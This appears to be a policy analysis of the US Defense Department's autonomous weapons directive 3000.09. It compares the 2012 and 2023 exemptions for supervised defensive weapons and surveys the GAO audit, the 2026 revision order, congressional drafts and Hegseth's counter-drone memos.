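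The act for fiscal 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last, according to the text in AGORA. The notice must be unclassified, though it too can have a classified annex. The act also extended the annual reports to cover legal reviews. A Senate panel has since backed further rules, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

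These laws may provide little information about defensive weapons. An exempt weapon doesn't need a waiver, so it never triggers a notice. It's also unclear whether every supervised defensive gun belongs in the annual report. Such guns are autonomous weapons under the directive, but the Congressional Research Service uses "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for weapons with a person out of the loop and treats supervised ones separately.

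The public can read the criteria for senior review and the reporting laws, but has no official list of weapons that have passed or failed that review since 2019. It also can't see the written justifications for exempt weapons or a count of waivers. Members of Congress may know more, since an unclassified report to a committee may not be published.

### How well do Pentagon teams follow the AI guidelines?

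The best recent public evidence on the internal checks is *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report examined how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" guidelines. Its cases included automatic target recognition, but it did not audit Directive 3000.09 or exempt weapons.

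GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in operational use. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, the six priorities the Pentagon set in 2021. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. All ten had taken at least one step towards proper governance.

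Ten projects are a small share of the 378 that Pentagon components had reported by February 2026, and GAO cautioned that its sample couldn't show how common these problems were. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that some of the projects were at an early stage. A team that doesn't yet know who will monitor its system may still have time to arrange monitoring. The three uncertain answers are still relevant here because the directive requires the services to monitor their autonomous weapons for changes that call for new tests.

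The 2023 text requires any AI in an autonomous weapon, exempt or not, to be consistent with the department's 2022 plan for carrying out the tenets. This gives the tenets more weight for weapons than Czyz's description of them as part of a memo, not a binding instruction, would suggest. Department records listed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work as unfinished in April 2026, and the division responsible for Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. A council meant to resolve problems with the guidelines didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

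GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council clear responsibilities and a meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had carried out neither by 22 October.

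## How much has the rule changed since 2012, and what is being revised in 2026?

The January 2023 version of the directive, the latest known, still appears to be in force. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, but news coverage up to 2 December 2026 contained no report of a new version. Officials called the 2023 rewrite minor. It changed little for a gun protecting the ship that carries it, but it also exempted some weapons that would have needed senior review under the 2012 text.

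### What officials said in 2023

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the rewrite, told reporters on the day it was released that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. Inside Defense quoted him describing relatively "minor clarifications and refinements". A second official, speaking anonymously, called the rewrite "a clarification, not a major change" in the department's own news story, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

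In May 2022, while the department was still considering the update, Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound, though some clarifications might help after ten years.

He wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand the directive in the same way. The old text was also out of date, because since 2012 the department had set up new offices, such as the Chief Digital and AI Office, and adopted principles for using AI. He said the approval requirements had not changed. Three officials still had to agree each time, although the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs had replaced the chairman, and two under secretaries now shared the work of a single acquisition chief.

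After leaving government, Horowitz gave the further reason that the war in Ukraine had shown how useful AI-enabled weapons could be when jamming cuts off remotely piloted ones. A change in warfare may call for a different policy, not just the clearer wording needed to address confusion, but Horowitz doesn't connect the war to any particular paragraph of the directive.

Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed with the officials about the size of the change, writing that the new text "revises, but does not radically change" the old one. The officials had presented this continuity as reassuring, but Human Rights Watch thought the original policy was too weak to keep and called the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

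### The exemption in both texts

In 2012 the Department of Defense exempted supervised weapons that defended crewed bases, ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. The table compares that exemption with later versions.

| Element | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" | Rewording |
| Targets | Anything except people | Materiel | Mostly rewording |
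| Defence of staffed bases | Static defence | Adds networked defence from another site | Clarifies, and may widen |
| Defence of crewed ships and vehicles | Onboard defence | Adds networked defence | Widens |
| Defence of uncrewed craft | Not exempt | Exempt, even if the defence is not local or the attack not urgent | Widens most |

Removing the word "human" from the definition of a supervised weapon changed little. Both glossaries define an operator as a person, so a machine supervising another machine wouldn't qualify under either text. The two definitions otherwise match.

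The change from "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" to "materiel targets" also makes little difference in air defence, because both versions permit targeting an incoming missile. The new wording may be slightly narrower, since a building isn't a person but might not count as materiel. That would matter only if someone tried to use the exemption for an attack on the ground.

The 2012 text did not require a weapon defending a base to be located on the base. A lawyer could have argued that a launcher on a nearby hill already qualified, and the 2023 text makes clear that it does.

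The 2012 wording was stricter for ships. Read literally, "onboard defense" covered a cruiser firing automatically at missiles heading for itself, but not at missiles heading for the aircraft carrier beside it. Commanders needed specific approval to use a weapon outside the exemptions, yet the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through senior review. Perhaps crews selected the targets themselves, or officials read "onboard" loosely or assumed that the review didn't apply to equipment already in service. If officials were already allowing this kind of defence, the 2023 wording brought the rule into line with practice and can fairly be called a "clarification".

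The official summary doesn't fit the paragraph on uncrewed craft. Under the 2012 text, a new supervised gun for defending an uncrewed vessel needed senior review before development and again before fielding, because the vessel was not a "manned" platform. Since 2023 it has needed neither review. Scharre and Kallenborn both remarked on the paragraph's loose limits, and their reading seems closer to the text than the official summary.

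Horowitz's later argument that ordinary reviews are enough doesn't fully answer them, because it was about the kinds of weapons that have protected bases and ships for decades. A weapon guarding an uncrewed boat has no comparable record. The gun might be the same model that has protected crewed ships since 1980, which would count in its favour. But nobody would be aboard to switch it off by hand, and a supervisor elsewhere would depend on a communications link.

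The 2023 rewrite also dropped a rule about lost communications. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to select new targets if communications failed. The Department of Defense replaced this with a broader condition, under which a weapon is exempt as semi-autonomous only if the department does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when it loses its link would fail both tests. But the old rule was clearer about accidents, because it specified what a weapon must not do when communications failed.

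### What else changed for exempt weapons

Some of the general rules became stricter in 2023. The 2012 text required a weapon to finish its engagements within the time its commander intended. The 2023 text added limits on area and other operating conditions, which is useful for an interceptor that might chase a target into civilian airspace. It also introduced the written justification for using the exemption and the AI rules that exempt weapons must follow.

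The 2023 directive broadened the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition required damage to people or objects that operators had not meant to target, while the new one covers force used "against" them, whether or not it hits. The second missile that USS Gettysburg fired in December 2024 narrowly missed a friendly jet, so it seems to fall only under the new definition. The change is an improvement because a near miss can reveal the same fault as a fatal shot.

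The 2023 text lowered the standard of proof. Under the 2012 text, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while under the 2023 text they have to provide "sufficient confidence". The department also added that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The newer wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat, and a defence that never fires cannot stop missiles. It also gives officials more discretion over how much risk to accept.

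The directive has therefore changed little in its general approach and in its treatment of the weapons that were already defending crewed ships and bases in 2012. It has changed more for uncrewed craft, and this is likely to matter more as the Pentagon buys more of them. By late 2026 the department was planning a command for uncrewed forces, to reach initial operating capability by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

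### The update ordered in June 2026

Trump ordered the latest revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update. It also required annual reviews to keep up with advances in AI.

The order gives no instruction about missile defence, drones or the exemptions, but it requires the update to fit the memorandum's wider policy. One aim of that policy is to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which officials could cite to justify exempting more weapons. Another is to adopt only AI that is reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. That aim would instead support keeping the supervision condition, and perhaps making it more precise.

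CSIS describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The department already had to revisit the policy periodically, every ten years according to Horowitz. The annual review will not necessarily change the directive each year. But if the conditions for exemption did change often, a weapon that was exempt when formal development began might need senior review by the time it was ready for fielding, because the service has to check its status at both points.

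On 24 July, Just Security still described the revision as pending. It argued for tightening the directive's definitions rather than overhauling it, including guidance on how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined. It also called on the Pentagon to address AI that plans or recommends attacks across a network of weapons. Both suggestions matter for air defence because an operator may approve an attack on a whole formation, and the software choosing the targets may run far from the launcher.

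The latest dated evidence that the Pentagon had not issued the update is Vincent's article of 2 December, which mentions no revised directive. This is weak evidence, since the article is about a memo setting deadlines for the new command. The Pentagon could also have issued an update without publishing it, although it released the directive publicly in 2012 and 2023, and the law would still require it to notify the defence committees within 30 days. If it had issued nothing by 2 December, the update was 90 days late by then.

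Horowitz was fairly relaxed about the order. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he wrote that people had already expected an update, that it made sense because the technology was changing quickly, and that a clearer document might also help the public. But he added that everything depended on the substance, which was unknown. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

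In February the Pentagon rejected contract limits that the AI company Anthropic wanted on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch took this as a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The dispute is some evidence of the department's attitude, but it concerned a supplier's terms, not supervised defence against missiles.

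Horowitz is probably right that commanders want reliable weapons. That is a reason to expect a sensible revision, but it doesn't replace checks on whether a service has acted on its own test results. The Army presumably wanted a reliable Patriot in 2003 too, yet prewar tests had already shown that the system misclassified aircraft.

A defence official told NOTUS in June that under the existing directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities. Two officers had made much the same mistake in 2021. If the department wrote the official's statement into the new version and meant it literally, the directive would rule out the automatic modes that the exemption was designed to allow. The official was probably using "in the loop" loosely, but the rewrite was supposed to clear up that confusion.

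### Senator Gallego's questions

On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the revision. Gallego (2026) first asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire against US troops involving autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting advice from AI. That breadth is sensible because a person decided to fire in the Gettysburg incident, and an exemption written only around automatic modes would not address such cases.

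Gallego also asked whether adversaries might deliberately provoke accidents. An ally might restrict US bases or flights after an American weapon killed its citizens or shot down its aircraft, so an enemy could gain more from deceiving a weapon than from destroying it. He did not mention the defensive exemption, but an air-defence battery on an ally's territory is an obvious target for such deception. False radar tracks and failed identification signals had already contributed to the Patriot accidents, though no enemy had planned them.

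He asked for answers by 26 June. When he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter, he had not heard back.

### The Senate's draft law

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress enacts that provision, the Pentagon could no longer remove the review by rewriting the directive.

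The draft would also require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, with a way to intervene or end an engagement and a fail-safe that lets people take manual control. Supervision is currently a condition only of the defensive exemptions, so the change would be largest for weapons outside them. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that would find its own target after launch and that no one could overrule. The 2023 directive would allow such a missile if it passed senior review, while the Senate's requirement might not.

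The draft could still impose new requirements on defensive weapons. It calls for records of the data and logic behind target selection, and for a central store of information on failures and near misses. Such records would have helped investigators of the Patriot shootdowns. The draft would also put the review into law, but the Arms Control Association's summary leaves it unclear whether the exemptions for defensive weapons would remain. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester would have to check that the weapons worked against realistic opponents, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

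A related House draft would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This could cover software that labels a radar track as hostile but leaves the decision to a person. Such software falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

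NOTUS reported in June that the Senate bill had not yet reached the floor. The bill would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. According to Vincent, the officials setting up the Pentagon's version of the command were still planning on 30 November for what to do if Congress did not act, which suggests the bill was not yet law. The committee's draft places no duty on the Pentagon until it becomes law.

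### Hegseth's counter-drone memos

Hegseth has meanwhile tried to speed up the ordinary approvals for counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes his memo of 28 September, which is separate from Directive 3000.09. The memo covered safety reviews, permission to use radio frequencies and approval to connect equipment to military networks. Hegseth wanted network approval to take days or weeks instead of months for systems that have already passed testing.

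He issued a corrected copy on 5 November. According to Vincent, it requires officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. The correction mostly concerned lawyers' roles. It removed references to a deputy general counsel for drone programmes and required the services to send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

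Vincent's reports on the two memos do not mention Directive 3000.09, and nothing they describe changes its definitions, its exemptions or who conducts senior review. The memos could still affect weapons exempt from senior review, because these depend entirely on the ordinary checks that Hegseth wants to accelerate. Faster paperwork would not necessarily make a weapon less safe, especially if the task force's shared library of hazard assessments saves each base from repeating the same work. Recording every refusal as a risk is more worrying, because it gives safety officials a reason to approve a weapon, and the reports describe no matching record of the risks of approving one too soon. The September memo applies to bases and other sites inside the United States, where a mistaken shot could hit a civilian aircraft.
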